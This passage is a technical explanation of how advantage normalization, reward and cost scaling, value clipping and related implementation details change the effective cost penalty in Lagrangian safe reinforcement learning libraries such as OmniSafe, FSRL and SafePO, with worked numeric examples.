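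FSRL, another open-source library, normalizes reward and cost advantages separately by default, so its effective multiplier is λσ_r/σ_c. It normalizes within each minibatch, whereas OmniSafe uses the whole batch. FSRL's effective multiplier can therefore change from one gradient step to the next while λ stays the same.

FSRL also clips only the reward part of the objective. Once an action with a positive reward advantage passes the upper limit on its probability ratio, cost alone determines which way its probability moves. If the action lowers cost, the gradient keeps raising its probability. The main safeguard against this is early stopping, which by default ends the update once the estimated KL divergence passes 0.03. OmniSafe instead passes a single combined advantage to its policy loss, so clipping removes the gradient from both reward and cost.

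The published descriptions of two other programs do not identify which variant they use. The documentation for SafePO, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes the line of code that subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, but does not show how the program normalizes the two beforehand. The Safety Gym paper by Ray and colleagues describes the objective, network sizes, batch sizes and cost limit of its baselines, whose code OpenAI released as safety-starter-agents, but its methods section does not mention advantage normalization. A researcher who rebuilt PPO-Lagrangian from that description could choose any of the three procedures and, in the example above, get prices that differ by a factor of up to ten.

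If a program combines reward and cost in the reward itself, before normalization, its critic must predict a quantity that depends on the multiplier. OmniSafe has an optional penalty that subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from each reward before computing advantages. Because the multiple is fixed, the critic has a stable quantity to predict. A learned multiplier keeps changing, and each change makes the critic's earlier predictions partly wrong. For this reason, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate critics for reward and cost. A program with separate critics can still keep λ as the weight on cost by combining the two raw advantages and normalizing only the result.

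### Does the multiplier cancel the rescaling?

An obvious objection is that λ adapts to the measured cost however the code scales the advantages. If normalization makes the weight on cost five times too high, λ should settle at a fifth of its usual value.

This is correct at a fixed point. Suppose training has converged, the average cost equals the limit, and the price that keeps it there is 1. The three programs in the example would hold λ at 0.2, 2 and 1, and all three would apply the same price to the same policy. Normalization then changes only the reported λ, so multiplier values from different codebases are not comparable. A λ of 0.2 in one can be as strict as a λ of 2 in another. A cap on λ can break the equivalence, because a program that needs λ = 2 cannot reach the right price if its cap is 1.

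Before convergence, the three programs raise the price of cost at different speeds. SafePO's documentation lists an initial λ of 0.001 and an Adam learning rate of 0.035, so λ moves by about 0.035 per update while the excess cost stays about the same size. If the right price is 1, the program that normalizes separately reaches it after about 6 updates, the one that combines first after about 29, and the one that only centers costs after about 57. With Ray and colleagues' batches of 30,000 steps, that is 180,000, 870,000 and 1.71 million steps out of a training run of 10 million, and the agent may exceed the limit throughout the delay.

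A slow start also raises the cost rate, one of Ray and colleagues' three metrics, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps over the whole of training. If the agent's cost per episode averages 35 above the limit during the 28 extra updates that separate the centering program from the one that combines first, then at 30 episodes per update, that adds 29,400 unsafe steps and raises the cost rate by about 0.003. This increase is about 12% of 0.025, the rate that corresponds to a limit of 25, and it occurs even if the two programs end with identical policies.

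When λ moves by 0.035, the price moves by 0.175 under separate normalization and by 0.0175 when the program only centers costs. Separate normalization is more likely to overshoot and make the agent too cautious, because the policy takes time to respond and λ keeps rising until the measured cost falls below the limit. In effect, the choice of normalization multiplies both the starting value and the learning rate of λ. OmniSafe's documentation warns that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to both settings, and that high values risk low reward while low values risk violating the constraint.

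Stooke and colleagues measured this sensitivity by varying the multiplier's learning rate in PPO-Lagrangian over a wide range. On a task in which a four-legged robot walks to goals, low rates made the cost swing above and below the limit in long, large cycles. Raising the rate shrank the swings and eventually removed them, but the highest rates reduced the return. On a button-pressing task, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the cost oscillations but made the weight on cost jump between its extremes, so the robot learned less about earning reward. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold difference in the weight on cost between FSRL's and OmniSafe's procedures in the example is half the hundredfold difference between those two rates.

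The same paper tests the objection more directly. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right multiplier ten times as large. If adaptation canceled constant rescalings, training should proceed much as before. Stooke and colleagues ran the simple point robot on a goal task with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, keeping the multiplier's settings fixed. The cost and return curves differed greatly. With rewards multiplied by 10, the multiplier behaved as if its settings were ten times smaller and had still not reached its full value when the run ended.

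The objection also depends on σ_r and σ_c staying constant. Suppose training with separate normalization has settled at λ = 0.2 and a price of 1, and the agent then learns to avoid most hazards. If σ_c falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the price rises to 2 although λ has not changed. The higher price pushes the agent further from hazards, which can lower σ_c again. If the agent instead starts to enter hazards more often, σ_c can grow, and the price then falls when it should rise. Updates to λ correct both errors, but only after the measured cost has moved away from the limit.

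In a program that centers costs without rescaling them, σ_r causes the drift. When an agent has just learned to reach goals, σ_r may grow from 0.1 to 0.5, which multiplies the weight of cost relative to reward by five. Combining the reward and cost advantages before normalizing avoids both kinds of drift. λ must still adapt, because the balance between reward and cost can change considerably during training, as Stooke and colleagues point out.

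Separate normalization works worst when costs are rare. Suppose that in a batch of 30,000 steps, three have a cost advantage of 1 and the rest have 0. Then σ_c is about 0.01, and dividing by it turns each of the three advantages into about 100. With σ_r = 0.5, a λ of 1 weights cost against reward as heavily as a λ of 50 would without normalization. If the batch contains no unsafe steps, the cost advantages consist only of the critic's prediction errors, and normalization scales these errors up to the size of the reward signal. λ falls in such a batch, but at 0.035 per update it takes about 29 updates to get from 1 to 0.

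This happens more often with lower cost limits and smaller minibatches. For an agent at Safety Gym's usual limit of 25, the standard deviation of the per-step cost is about 0.16, far from zero. At a limit of 1 it would be about 0.03. Even at a limit of 25, a random minibatch of 64 steps has about a 20% chance of containing no unsafe step. GAE spreads each cost over the steps before it, so even these minibatches usually carry some cost information, but σ_c can vary widely between minibatches. FSRL's code also lacks the small constant that OmniSafe adds to the divisor, so nothing limits the result when the standard deviation is close to zero.

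CPO also depends on the size of the cost advantages, because it compares a predicted change in cost with the room left under the limit.

### Dividing by 1 + λ

Most Lagrangian code makes one more adjustment. After combining the advantages, OmniSafe divides the result by 1 + λ:

$$\frac{\hat A^R-\lambda \hat A^C}{1+\lambda}=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,\hat A^R-\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\hat A^C$$

SafePO also divides the reward and cost terms by 1 + λ, and FSRL does so by default. The weights on the two terms then add up to 1. At λ = 0 all the weight is on reward, at λ = 1 it is evenly split, and at λ = 9 cost has 90% of it. Dividing both terms by the same number leaves the effective multiplier unchanged.

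Stooke and colleagues introduced the division to control the size of the update, because a large λ can change the policy's parameters so much at once that learning becomes unstable. They used it in all their experiments, including those with the ordinary Lagrangian baseline. *CSPO*, which uses their method as a baseline, describes the division as keeping the gradient's direction while normalizing its size. The division is easy to miss. In OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian file, the function that combines the advantages includes it, but the formula documented for the policy loss omits it.

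*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes another approach to the same problem. If an agent takes a long time to discover how to satisfy a constraint, the multiplier can grow very large in the meantime and then cause very large policy updates. The paper replaces the multipliers with softmax weights, which are positive and add up to 1. With a single constraint, the weight on cost relative to reward is then exp(z − a), where z is learned and a is constant. Equal steps in z multiply this relative weight by equal factors, whereas equal steps in an ordinary λ add equal amounts to it.

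The effect of dividing by 1 + λ depends on how the program turns a gradient into a step. In plain gradient descent, the step is proportional to the gradient, so at λ = 9 the division makes the step ten times smaller.

Adam cancels most of the effect of this division. If λ stays near 9, the division shrinks the gradient and Adam's running estimate of its size by the same factor, so the step hardly changes. But at usual settings the estimate averages over roughly a thousand gradient steps, so it lags behind a sudden change in λ. Such changes are rare when the multiplier moves by 0.035 per update. A controller that reacts directly to the current excess cost can raise λ by several units at once, and the division then prevents a burst of oversized steps.

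The division also matters under Adam when other terms share the policy's parameters. Stooke and colleagues' critics shared parameters with the policy, so without the division, a rising λ would have increased the policy's influence on those parameters relative to the critics'. The division matters too when the gradient's length is capped, as OmniSafe can do to the policy gradient before Adam processes it. Without the division, a large λ would make the gradient reach the cap more often.

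For the KL-limited step in TRPO-Lagrangian, the division has no effect apart from numerical tolerances. TRPO's step is

$$\Delta\theta=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g$$

where g is the gradient, F the matrix that measures KL divergence, and δ the limit. Dividing g by 1 + λ divides F⁻¹g by the same amount and multiplies the square root by it, so the two changes cancel exactly. The factor 1/σ_r that normalization puts in front of the combined advantage cancels in the same way. The effective multiplier does not cancel, because it changes the direction of g. Normalization can therefore make TRPO-Lagrangian too cautious or too reckless, but it cannot make its steps too long. In PPO-Lagrangian it can affect both the direction and the length.

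The effect of dividing by 1 + λ also depends on how advantages are normalized. In the earlier example, a program that only centers costs needs λ = 2 for a price of 1, and one that normalizes separately needs λ = 0.2. Their combined advantages are identical before the division. The first program then divides them by 3 and the second by 1.2, so the first program's policy gradient is 2.5 times smaller. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the gradient's size roughly constant only if reward and cost advantages are similar in size to begin with, which centering alone does not ensure.

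### Making λ independent of the reward scale

Stooke and colleagues also tried to give λ the same meaning in every task. Their main contribution was a new rule for updating it. The ordinary rule adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Their PID rule adds a proportional term, which responds to the current violation, and a derivative term, which responds when cost is rising:

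$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\Delta+K_I I+K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Δ is the measured cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of Δ (floored at zero), and ∂ is the increase in cost since an earlier iteration, or zero if cost has fallen. Each constant K sets the strength of one term. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary rule.

The new rule does not make λ independent of scale. If rewards grow tenfold, the right λ grows tenfold too, and so must the starting value and all three constants. Stooke and colleagues therefore multiplied the cost gradient by a balancing factor, the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient:

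$$\beta=\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta J_R\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_\theta J_C\rVert}$$

With this factor, λ = 1 means that reward and cost contribute equally to the update, whatever their units. In the experiment with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, the factor made the learning curves nearly identical. It gave similar results on a harder task with the four-legged robot. Another factor, based on how far the policy would move if it followed reward alone or cost alone, also worked but produced less uniform curves.

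Separate normalization has the same effect on the multiplier as the balancing factor, though only the balancing factor was designed for it. The effective multiplier is λβ with the balancing factor and λσ_r/σ_c with separate normalization, and both grow tenfold when rewards do. A program that normalizes reward advantages, as OmniSafe and FSRL do, would remove the tenfold change before it reached the policy. Stooke and colleagues' unbalanced runs were so sensitive to reward scale because nothing in their program removed such changes. They suggested that normalizing rewards and costs with running statistics might have a similar effect but did not test it.

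These results show that one set of constants can work across reward scales, but not that balancing gives a better policy than well-chosen constants would without it. The factor β has the same weakness with rare costs, since it becomes very large when the cost gradient is close to zero. Stooke and colleagues smoothed β over several iterations, which softens sudden changes but not lasting ones.

On four Safety Gym tasks, the proportional term reduced total violations over a wide range of integral rates, so an error in the effective learning rate did less harm. This benefit may not extend to problems with several constraints. *LOCU* (2026), which proposes a method for such problems, tested a PID version of PPO-Lagrangian with constants similar to those in the original paper. Costs stayed reasonably steady near their limits only in a narrow range around an integral rate of 0.001.

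Researchers disagree on whether to remove differences in scale. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) argues for keeping them, because normalizing each reward term's advantages separately would erase the terms' relative sizes. Its method for training robots centers each term's advantages and divides them all by the standard deviation of their sum. If the terms are Â^R and −λÂ^C, this is the same as combining them first and then normalizing, so the weight of cost relative to reward remains λ.

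*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) takes the opposite view, normalizing each reward and cost separately before combining them. The paper adds constraints to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each attempt at a task by comparing its reward with those of other attempts at the same task. If the program combined rewards and costs first, the standard deviation it divides by would depend on the multipliers, so changing one multiplier would rescale every term.

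The two recommendations suit different problems. When a designer has chosen the size of each reward term, the relative sizes reflect what the designer wants, and separate normalization discards that information. A learned multiplier can compensate for the lost scale, by the fixed-point argument, and separate normalization then gives it a more predictable range. But this benefit depends on σ_c staying well above zero, which it may not do once an agent has learned to be very safe.

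### The same step without a constraint

Advantage normalization got little attention in ordinary reinforcement learning because it seemed to matter little. In a large study of robot control, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing advantages within each minibatch hardly affected performance. The algebra above suggests that this is because, with reward alone, dividing by σ_r changes only the length of the gradient, and Adam cancels most of that change. The finding does not carry over to a Lagrangian method, where dividing the reward and cost advantages by different numbers also changes the gradient's direction.

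Recent work on language models has found larger effects, mostly from small standard deviations. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *REINFORCE++* that when the answers earn similar rewards, this standard deviation approaches zero and the advantages become very large. Their method divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. After training on only 30 competition mathematics problems, GRPO solved 95% of them but none of a new set on the first attempt, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% of the training problems and 2.5% of the new ones. In a broader test in which models used Python to solve problems, the version of REINFORCE++ for complex tasks averaged 24.1% and GRPO 22.6%, but the two also differed in how they penalized KL divergence.

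Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) dropped advantage normalization in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*. As a policy approaches the best it can do, its advantages should shrink toward zero and its updates should fade. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation prevents this and turns the remaining estimation noise into a strong training signal. The researchers tested the change on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Removing normalization left the training reward about the same and raised accuracy on a separate competition. It also kept the advantages small, whereas with normalization they kept growing as the model neared a perfect score.

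The same thing can happen to a constrained agent's cost advantages long before the agent masters its task. Once it rarely enters a hazard, the cost advantages contain little besides the critic's errors. Normalizing them separately scales those errors up to unit variance, and they affect the policy update as long as λ is above zero.

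## Scaling observations, rewards and costs

Besides normalizing advantages, most PPO and TRPO programs rescale the observations and rewards from the environment, and sometimes the costs. Scaling observations mainly affects how well the networks learn, while scaling rewards or costs can also change how heavily cost counts against reward. If the rule that updates the multiplier λ uses the scaled cost, λ can fall while the agent is exceeding the cost limit.

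### Running observation normalization

The first layer of a neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The starting weights are similar in size for all inputs, so an input with large values dominates the sum. Suppose a robot has a wheel-speed sensor with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, and a tilt sensor with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Before training, a typical change in speed alters the sum about 400 times as much as a typical change in tilt. With tanh activations, large inputs also push the layer's output close to 1 or −1, where the gradient is almost zero and learning is slow.

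Normalization puts both sensors on the same scale. The program does not know their means and standard deviations in advance, so it estimates them as readings arrive. The normalizer in OmniSafe carries out three operations on each sensor at every step:

1. It updates the running mean and standard deviation with the new reading.
2. It subtracts the mean from the reading and divides by the standard deviation, or by 0.01 if the standard deviation is smaller than that.
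3. It clips the result to a set range, which for observations is −5 to 5.

The first reading passes through unchanged, because a single reading has no standard deviation. The first three steps might look like this:

| Step | Speed | Mean, standard deviation | Network input | Tilt | Mean, standard deviation | Network input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30, none | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00, none | 0.00 |
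| 2 | 50 | 40, 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.02, 0.028 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 100 | 60, 36.1 | 1.11 | 0.02 | 0.02, 0.020 | 0.00 |

At step 2 the speed reading is 1,250 times the tilt reading, but the network receives 0.71 for both.

Clipping limits the effect of extreme readings but hides how extreme they are. Once the mean and standard deviation of the speed have settled at 40 and 20, every speed above 140 becomes 5, so the policy receives the same value for a wheel turning at 140 as for one spinning freely at 240.

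The smallest allowed divisor also differs between programs. Andrychowicz and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶, while OmniSafe uses 0.01. If a sensor's readings have a standard deviation of 0.001, the scaled inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in the first program and 0.1 in OmniSafe.

### Policy changes without a gradient step

The robot's action depends on the running statistics as well as the network's weights, so the policy can change even when the optimizer has not taken a step. Suppose the network's average action is half the normalized speed. With a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20, a speed of 70 becomes 1.5 and the average action is 0.75. If the robot then drives faster and the running mean rises to 50 while the standard deviation stays at 20, the same speed becomes 1.0 and the average action is 0.5.

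Neither TRPO's KL limit nor PPO's clipping restrains this change. OmniSafe stores observations after normalizing them, so the update compares the old and new networks on identical inputs. Any shift in the statistics during the next round of data collection changes the policy beyond what the update measured. CPO's theoretical bound on violations also omits this shift, because it covers only the change made by the update. In a program that instead stored raw observations and normalized them again later, PPO's probability ratios would no longer start at 1 if the statistics had changed in the meantime.

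The shift is largest early in training. With 30,000 steps per iteration, the second iteration supplies half of all the data so far, and the hundredth supplies 1%. Late in training, the statistics adapt too slowly because they still include data from the early policy. According to the documentation of Gymnasium, a library with a standard interface to reinforcement learning tasks, observations will not be normalized correctly if the normalizer is new or the policy has changed recently.

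### Why a saved policy needs its statistics

A policy trained on normalized observations needs the normalizer's running averages as well as the network's weights. Without them, the network in the example above would receive a raw speed of 70 and output an action of 35 instead of 0.75. OmniSafe saves the observation normalizer along with the model, with a note in its code to load it when evaluating. Stable Baselines, a general-purpose library derived from OpenAI's Baselines, saves the running averages separately, so a user who copies only the model file loses them.

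Starting a fresh normalizer does not solve the problem, even after many episodes. Suppose speed had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20 during training, but the trained robot usually drives at 60. The training statistics turn 60 into 0.5. A fresh normalizer is computed only from the trained robot's speeds, so its mean settles near 60 and the same speed becomes roughly 0.

This can happen in OmniSafe. Its adapter code creates one copy of the environment for training and another for evaluation, and gives each its own new observation normalizer. This doesn't affect PPO-Lagrangian's training curves, because OmniSafe records returns and costs in the training copy. But anyone who runs the trained policy in the evaluation copy without loading the saved statistics is testing a different policy, whose cost may be higher or lower than the trained policy's. The statistics should also stay frozen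 during a test, as Gymnasium's wrapper allows, or the policy will change as the test runs.

### Evidence for normalizing observations

In one group of experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues randomly varied observation normalization and clipping, value normalization, advantage normalization, gradient clipping, PPO's ε and the learning rate. Observation normalization was crucial for good performance on every task except Hopper. They found little evidence that clipping the normalized observations at 1, 2, 5 or 10 helped. They suggest clipping mainly to protect against extreme readings when a simulation becomes unstable.

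Those tasks had no cost signal. For constrained tasks, SafePO's documentation reports that observation normalization consistently improved results, but it gives no figures and does not specify whether this means more reward, less cost or both. Since the two sources agree, a baseline without observation normalization is probably at a disadvantage, though it is unclear how large that disadvantage is on constrained tasks.

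The benefit also depends on how an environment represents its sensor readings. Ray and colleagues tried to keep Safety Gym's observations small, ideally between −1 and 1 with a mean of zero. For example, they represented each angle by its sine and cosine so that the reading would not jump when a robot turned past 360 degrees. They later found that some components still had large values and suggested that shifting and scaling might be useful.

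### Reward scaling

PPO programs usually treat rewards differently from observations. Engstrom and colleagues wrote out the procedure in OpenAI's Baselines. The program keeps a running discounted sum of rewards, tracks the standard deviation of that sum, and divides each new reward by it:

$$R_t=\gamma R_{t-1}+r_t,\qquad \tilde r_t=\frac{r_t}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_t)}$$

Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, without subtracting a mean. Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step, γ is 0.99, and the sum restarts at zero in each episode. The sum grows from 1 to 1.99 to 2.97 and approaches 100. Over a 1,000-step episode its standard deviation is about 20, so each reward becomes about 0.05. The critic then predicts future returns of about 5 instead of 100.

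Libraries differ in what they call "reward normalization". Gymnasium's `NormalizeReward` wrapper works much like the Baselines procedure. OmniSafe's reward normalizer instead treats rewards like observations, subtracting their running mean, dividing by the standard deviation of individual rewards, and clipping the result at ±5.

Subtracting the mean is harmless when all episodes have the same length, because it lowers every return by the same amount. It can create a bad incentive when episodes can end early. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for standing and 2 for walking, and the running mean and standard deviation are 1.5 and 0.5. After normalization, a standing step is worth −1 and a walking step +1. A robot that cannot yet walk gets a higher return by falling over at once, which ends the episode, than by standing for another 500 steps. Under the Baselines procedure, standing would still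 earn a positive reward.

Engstrom and colleagues found that reward scaling was necessary to reach the highest rewards on Humanoid and Walker2d. Their search over settings for PPO without objective clipping suggests that the best form of scaling varies by task. The best configuration for Humanoid divided rewards by the standard deviation of their discounted sum, while those for Walker2d and Hopper used the standard deviation of individual rewards. The best reward clipping ranges went from ±2.5 on Hopper to ±30 on Walker2d. However, each configuration was the best in only one search, and it differed from the others in several settings.

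Reward normalization did not always help in SafePO's experiments, particularly on the Hopper and Walker2d velocity tasks, in which a robot earns reward for running but incurs cost above a set speed. This seems to conflict with the benefit that Engstrom and colleagues found on Walker2d. SafePO's documentation doesn't explain the result, but at least two explanations are plausible. Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so subtracting the mean reward could hurt performance there. Reward scaling can also change the weight of cost relative to reward, and the earlier experiments did not involve cost.

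### Value normalization

Value normalization rescales what the critic learns and leaves the rewards alone. In the version that Andrychowicz and colleagues tested, the program tracks the mean μ_V and standard deviation σ_V of the critic's training targets. The network learns to predict normalized targets, and the program converts its output back to the original units:

$$V(s)=\mu_V+\sigma_V\,V_{\mathrm{out}}(s)$$

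If returns average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, a network trained on normalized returns outputs 0.5 for a state worth 110. Without normalization, its output would have to rise from near zero to 110 during training.

Value normalization was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues were not sure why, but suspected that normalization changes how fast the critic learns. They recommend testing it on each task.

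A constrained program has two critics whose targets can differ greatly in size. When γ is 0.99, an agent that spends 2.5% of its time in hazards has an expected discounted future cost of about 2.5, while one that receives a reward of 1 per step has a discounted future reward of about 100. Value normalization with separate statistics for each critic would give both networks targets of similar size. Because the program converts the predictions back before computing advantages, one unit of cost still counts as much as λ units of reward at that stage. Reward scaling also gives the critic smaller targets, but the advantages stay in the scaled units.

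### How scaling changes the trade-off

Suppose a program divides rewards by k_r and costs by k_c, and the critics learn to predict the scaled signals. The advantages then shrink by the same factors:

$$\frac{\hat A^R}{k_r}-\lambda\frac{\hat A^C}{k_c}=\frac{1}{k_r}\Big[\hat A^R-\lambda\frac{k_r}{k_c}\hat A^C\Big]$$

The effective multiplier is now λk_r/k_c. If reward scaling divides rewards by 20, as in the example above, and costs are not scaled, a λ of 1 makes one unsafe step count as much as 20 units of the original reward.

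A programmer can easily scale the reward but not the cost by accident. Safety Gym returns the reward in the usual place and the cost in a separate dictionary called `info`, so a reward-scaling wrapper from a general-purpose library changes only the reward. Someone who adds a cost critic and a multiplier to working PPO code may not notice that the two signals are now in different units.

The divisor also changes during training, because the standard deviation of the discounted sum usually grows as the agent learns to earn more reward. If it rises from 20 to 40, the penalty for an unsafe step doubles in units of the original reward, even if λ stays the same. As with advantage normalization, the multiplier corrects for this only after a delay.

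Standardizing the reward and cost advantages separately cancels the scale factors k_r and k_c. OmniSafe centers its cost advantages without dividing by their standard deviation, so k_c remains. When reward advantages are standardized, turning on reward scaling has little effect on the weight of cost relative to reward, but turning on cost normalization changes it a lot.

If an agent has spent 2.5% of its steps in hazards, OmniSafe's cost normalizer changes the cost of a safe step from 0 to −0.16 and the cost of an unsafe step from 1 to 6.2, which it then clips to 5. The difference between the two costs grows from 1 to about 5.2, so the same λ gives cost roughly five times as much weight.

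The clip takes effect whenever fewer than about 3.8% of all steps so far have been unsafe, or 38 in a 1,000-step episode. It also helps when costs are rare by limiting the gap between safe and unsafe steps. If only 0.5% of steps have been unsafe, dividing by the standard deviation alone would widen that gap to about 14, but clipping keeps it near 5. Normalizing cost advantages separately doesn't impose this limit.

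Clipping can shrink large rewards without shrinking small ones, and no value of λ can undo this. In Safety Gym's goal task, the robot earns small rewards for moving toward the goal and a larger one for reaching it. If the standard deviation of individual rewards is 0.1, a bonus of 1 for reaching the goal becomes about 10 after normalization, and clipping at 5 cuts it in half but leaves the small rewards unchanged. Unlike rescaling every reward, shrinking only the bonus can change which policy is best.

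### Which cost reaches the multiplier

The cost limit is a number of events. In Safety Gym, a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The rule that updates λ must compare this limit with a cost in the same units.

If a program divided costs by 2 and used the scaled total to update λ, an agent with 40 unsafe steps per episode would appear to have a cost of 20. With a limit of 25, the program would lower λ even though the agent was 15 steps over the limit.

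Subtracting a running mean is worse. Suppose an agent has 60 unsafe steps in every 1,000-step episode. After normalization, each of its 940 safe steps has a cost of about −0.25 and each unsafe step about 3.96, so the episode total is zero. The total would also be zero at a steady 100 or 200 unsafe steps, because it measures only whether the agent is less safe than its past average. Zero is below a limit of 25, so λ would fall to zero and stay there if the agent never improved.

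OmniSafe avoids this error by keeping two versions of the cost. Its cost wrapper saves the original value in `info` before normalizing, and the adapter adds up the saved values to get the episode cost. The PPO-Lagrangian code updates the multiplier λ from the average of these unscaled totals. The data buffer stores the normalized costs and uses them to compute the cost advantages. With cost normalization on, λ therefore still responds to the true number of unsafe steps, but each change in λ has a larger effect on the policy.

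This safeguard works only if the wrapper saves the original costs. Otherwise, the adapter adds up whatever costs it receives and gives no warning, so a custom wrapper that rescales costs without saving the originals would send scaled costs to the multiplier.

SafePO's documentation describes a wrapper that controls how observations, rewards and costs are normalized, but the code printed there normalizes only observations. The multiplier update takes the total cost of the current episodes, and the example passes in a cost of 50 against a limit of 25. In that setup, the policy and the multiplier both use unscaled costs. The documentation lists cost normalization among the settings that noticeably affect performance, but reports no finding about it.

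Other changes to the cost signal can cause the same mismatch. MASA, a newer safe reinforcement learning library, keeps the cost separate from the reward but can reshape it to indicate how close the agent is to breaking a rule. At each step it adds γΦ(q′) − Φ(q) to the cost, where q and q′ are the stages of progress toward a violation before and after the step, and Φ gives each stage a score. If Φ stays at 1 throughout a 1,000-step episode and γ is 0.99, each step's cost falls by 0.01 and the episode total by 10. If the multiplier were updated by comparing this total with a limit of 25, the agent could take 35 unsafe steps without exceeding the limit.

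## Value clipping, learning-rate annealing and network initialization

The scale of rewards and costs also determines how much value clipping, another detail in OpenAI's Baselines code, slows a critic's learning. Learning-rate annealing slows the policy's learning instead, and initialization sets the agent's initial behavior. The main experiments on these details used tasks without a cost signal, so their consequences for constrained methods have to be derived from the formulas and the code, and are marked as derived below.

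### Value clipping

A critic normally learns by reducing the squared difference between its prediction V and a target V_targ, which is an estimate of the discounted reward or cost that followed. The Baselines code uses the larger of two squared errors instead, as Engstrom and colleagues write out:

$$L^V=\max\Big[(V-V_{\mathrm{targ}})^2,\ \big(\mathrm{clip}(V,\,V_{\mathrm{old}}-\epsilon,\,V_{\mathrm{old}}+\epsilon)-V_{\mathrm{targ}}\big)^2\Big]$$

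V_old is the critic's prediction before the current update. Suppose it is 0, the target is 5 and ε is 0.2. The loss then behaves as follows:

| New prediction V | Plain error | Clipped error | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24.01 | 24.01 | Raises V |
| 0.3 | 22.09 | 23.04 | None |
| −0.3 | 28.09 | 27.04 | Raises V |

Once V passes 0.2, the clipped error is larger than the unclipped error and no longer depends on V, so the gradient is zero. The critic can therefore approach the target by only about 0.2 per iteration and needs at least about 25 iterations to get from 0 to 5. The limit is approximate because a gradient step can overshoot the edge of the range, and gradients from other states can push V further through the shared weights. If V moves away from the target instead, the unclipped error is larger and its gradient still corrects the prediction.

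A clip range of 0.2 limits a unitless probability ratio in the policy's objective, but in the critic's loss it limits a change in predicted return, so its effect there depends on the size of the rewards. Stable Baselines' *Source code for stable_baselines.ppo2.ppo2* includes a warning about this dependence, but by default it uses the policy's clip range for the critic too. For a robot that receives a reward of 1 per step with γ = 0.99, the return is about 100, or about 5 after the reward scaling in the previous section. At 0.2 per iteration, the critic needs about 25 iterations to reach the return with reward scaling and about 500 without it. A full run in Ray and colleagues' benchmark had only about 333 iterations.

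Engstrom and colleagues found no clear benefit from value clipping. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it hurt performance at every threshold they tried. They also found that the Huber loss, which grows more slowly than the squared error once an error passes a threshold, did worse than the squared error on all five tasks. Value clipping and the Huber loss both weaken the critic's response to large errors, which may be why they hurt performance. The ICLR Blog Track post includes value clipping only to reproduce the original program.

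Value normalization hurt performance on Walker2d in Andrychowicz and colleagues' study, while reward scaling helped there in Engstrom and colleagues' study. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that this could be because they had turned value clipping off for their normalization experiment. The example above supports their suggestion. When clipping is on, the critic reaches smaller targets sooner, so part of the benefit of scaling may come from undoing a delay that clipping caused.

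#### A cost critic that lags

The same delay affects a cost critic, though this is calculated here rather than reported in a study. An agent that spends 50 of every 1,000 steps in hazards has a discounted future cost of about 5. If the cost critic starts near 0 and ε is 0.2, it takes at least about 25 iterations to reach that level, or 750,000 steps with Ray and colleagues' batch size. If the agent spends 150 of every 1,000 steps in hazards, the critic takes about 75 iterations.

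The critic's lag is largest in the most dangerous states. Suppose the correct prediction is 0.2 in an open area and 5 in a corridor full of hazards. After one iteration the critic can predict 0.2 for both, and after ten iterations it can predict 0.2 and 2. Until it catches up, it understates how much worse the corridor is. An equal underestimate in every state would do little harm, because it would shift all cost advantages by nearly the same constant, and subtracting the batch mean would remove that shift.

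The policy then learns too little about distant hazards. If the cost critic predicts 0 everywhere, GAE weights a cost 50 steps ahead by (0.99 × 0.95)⁵⁰, or about 0.05. With an accurate critic, the weight would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, because the critic's prediction would rise as soon as the agent took the action that led to the hazard.

The Lagrange multiplier λ does not have this delay, because it is updated from measured episode costs, not the critic's predictions. It keeps rising while the policy responds weakly, and it may be too high by the time the critic catches up. Later, after the agent has learned to avoid hazards, a clipped critic's predictions fall by only about 0.2 per iteration, so they remain too high in places where the agent is now safe.

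Most code for constrained baselines avoids the problem. OmniSafe trains both critics on the plain squared error, as does the PPO program in Spinning Up. SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, a summary of the code behind the Safety Gym baselines, reports that this code also omits value clipping. FSRL includes value clipping as an option, off by default, that applies the policy's ε to every critic, including those for cost. The program raises an error if a user turns it on without reward normalization. The risk is greatest for a researcher who adds a cost critic to PPO code derived from Baselines and copies the reward critic's loss.

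### Learning-rate annealing

For robot tasks, Baselines anneals Adam's learning rate by lowering it in a straight line from 0.0003 to 0:

$$\alpha_k=\alpha_0\Big(1-\frac{k}{K}\Big)$$

Here k is the current iteration and K the planned number of iterations. Halfway through training, Adam's steps are about half as long.

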